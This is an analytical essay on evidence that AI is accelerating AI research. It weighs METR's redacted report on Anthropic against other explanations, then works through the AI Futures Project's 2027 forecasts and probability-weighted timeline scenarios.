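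Few models support the newer, steeper line, and some of the most important are unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. dprkay (2026) noticed in a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models. They may be versions of the same underlying models as the public ones. If so, they add little independent evidence.

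METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it had less evidence that AI had. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The AI Futures Project points out that speeding up overall progress is much harder than making employees more productive by the same factor. A 12-fold gain in productivity would speed up progress only 1.7-fold if each doubling of productivity sped it up by about 16%.

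Most of the remaining evidence is secret because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report, which according to thezvi ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, though he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of the report's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

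METR's judgement still deserves some weight. Anthropic could redact evidence, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of METR's team disagreed about the findings, and outsiders can't tell which side the redacted evidence supports.

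### Other explanations for the speed-up

80,000 Hours describes how the philosopher Toby Ord read the published scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord found that progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.4. Similarly, dprkay found that the scores fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

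When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through its earlier record-setting models, while Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. METR's steeper line rises by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. As a rough check, if 5.8 of one year's 29 points came from a larger training run, the other 23 would be about 1.5 times the old pace.

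A jump in scores doesn't explain why growth afterwards was faster. nostalgebraist proposed a cause in a reply to METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. When the frontier sped up with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, most of the change came from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled. Anthropic's pace didn't make a similar jump until late 2025, so each company sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. Perhaps Anthropic only began to benefit in late 2025 from the large-scale reinforcement learning that had helped OpenAI a year earlier.

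This alternative is plausible, and the timing partly supports it. A model released in late 2025 was mostly built before then, so coding agents that became useful that autumn could not have done much to improve it. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part at first, but it argues that AI explains most of the speed-up now. 80,000 Hours reports that the hidden evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously.

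If Anthropic has adopted a better training method, its pace of progress should stay at roughly the new level and eventually fall back as the method stops yielding gains. If its models are speeding up research, the pace should keep rising as they improve, and OpenAI should see a second acceleration once its agents are equally useful. A year of scores from both companies would help show which explanation is right.

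### Why the AI Futures authors moved to 2027

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts earlier. The group mainly forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all the group's forecasters expected it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given roughly a 40% chance of something similar by 2050.

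METR's figures imply that AI is speeding up progress by an estimated factor of 1.7. Attributing to AI 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same figure. If the total speed-up were 1.4, as in Ord's reading, the same 80% would give a factor of only 1.3.

They then used several methods to estimate the date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
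| Recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growing research gains per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Self-reported productivity gains, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The agreement among these dates is less impressive than it seems, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or other data from Anthropic. An error in that data would affect several rows at once. The straight line and the extensions of automation levels and productivity also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates earlier.

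The February 2027 date comes from running the model many times with different parameters and discarding every run that doesn't reproduce the 1.7 figure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only the matching runs treats the measurement as certain. Suppose instead that METR had a 50% chance of reporting such a speed-up if it was real, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Starting from 4%, the probability that it was real would rise to 17%, or to 51% if the chance of a false report were 2% instead of 10%.

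The 4% came from an uncertain model, which Lifland and colleagues conclude was wrong. That is a fair response to a surprise, but it also weakens the case for trusting the same model's date. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implies slower growth than in a typical run that matches only the November figure. They published quickly and acknowledged possible errors, but doubted that these would change their main conclusions.

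### From one developer to the whole field

Anthropic's data should change a forecast for Anthropic more than a forecast for AI in general. Suppose a forecaster had expected a speed-up of 1.2 in 2026, with a 95% range from 0.8 to 1.8. (According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3.) If the forecaster treats METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a 95% range around 2, combining it with the earlier forecast on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.5 for Anthropic. If speed-ups at different companies typically differ by about a third, the estimate for the field rises only from 1.2 to about 1.35.

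The case for a larger change is that the frontier depends on the leading company, and nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic has taken the lead. If Anthropic keeps up its new pace while ahead, the frontier will move at that pace even if no other company speeds up. But its growth should slow once it has no one left to copy if it was mostly catching up. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli set out to challenge METR's result using public data on other companies' models, and told readers he ended up convinced.

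Anthropic has also accepted the finding in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic then said in its stock-market filing that it had crossed its own threshold of two years of progress in one year. But Anthropic and METR looked at the same data, so their agreement is not a second measurement.

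In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate progress, using figures from OpenAI and Google and explaining that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. The strongest evidence of acceleration therefore comes from different companies than the strongest evidence of a gap between test results and real work. Both the acceleration and the gap could be real, since METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

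### Mixing steady, slower and stalled growth

A forecaster who can't choose between these accounts can take a weighted average of their predictions. Suppose the question is when the 50% time horizon will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year. That is about seven doublings from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in May 2026.

If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a working year around September 2028. If growth slows to one doubling a year, it will get there in May 2033. Assuming a standard deviation of one year for the first date and two and a half years for the second, the chance of reaching a working year by the end of 2030 is 99% with steady growth, 17% with slower growth and zero if growth stalls below a working year.

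| Weight on steady / slower / stalled | Chance by the end of 2030 | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 73% | early 2029 |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 46% | autumn 2031 |
| 15% / 30% / 55% | 20% | none |

The last row has no median date because in more than half of the cases the horizon never reaches a working year. All three rows use the same data and growth rates.

One of the weights could come from the rule that a trend should last about as long again as it already has, but the result depends on the trend's starting date. A trend that began in 2019 would have a 75% chance of lasting the 28 more months required under steady growth, and one that began with reasoning models in September 2024 would have a 42% chance. Those figures are close to the weights on steady growth in the top and middle rows.

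New evidence changes forecasters' weights but doesn't remove their differences. The reading that favoured the four-month trend by 1.2 to 1 would raise the middle row's chance from 46% to 50% if it counted equally against slower and stalled growth. If METR's report on Anthropic were three times as likely under steady growth as under either alternative, the chance would rise to 70% in the middle row, 88% in the top row, and only 38% in the bottom row.
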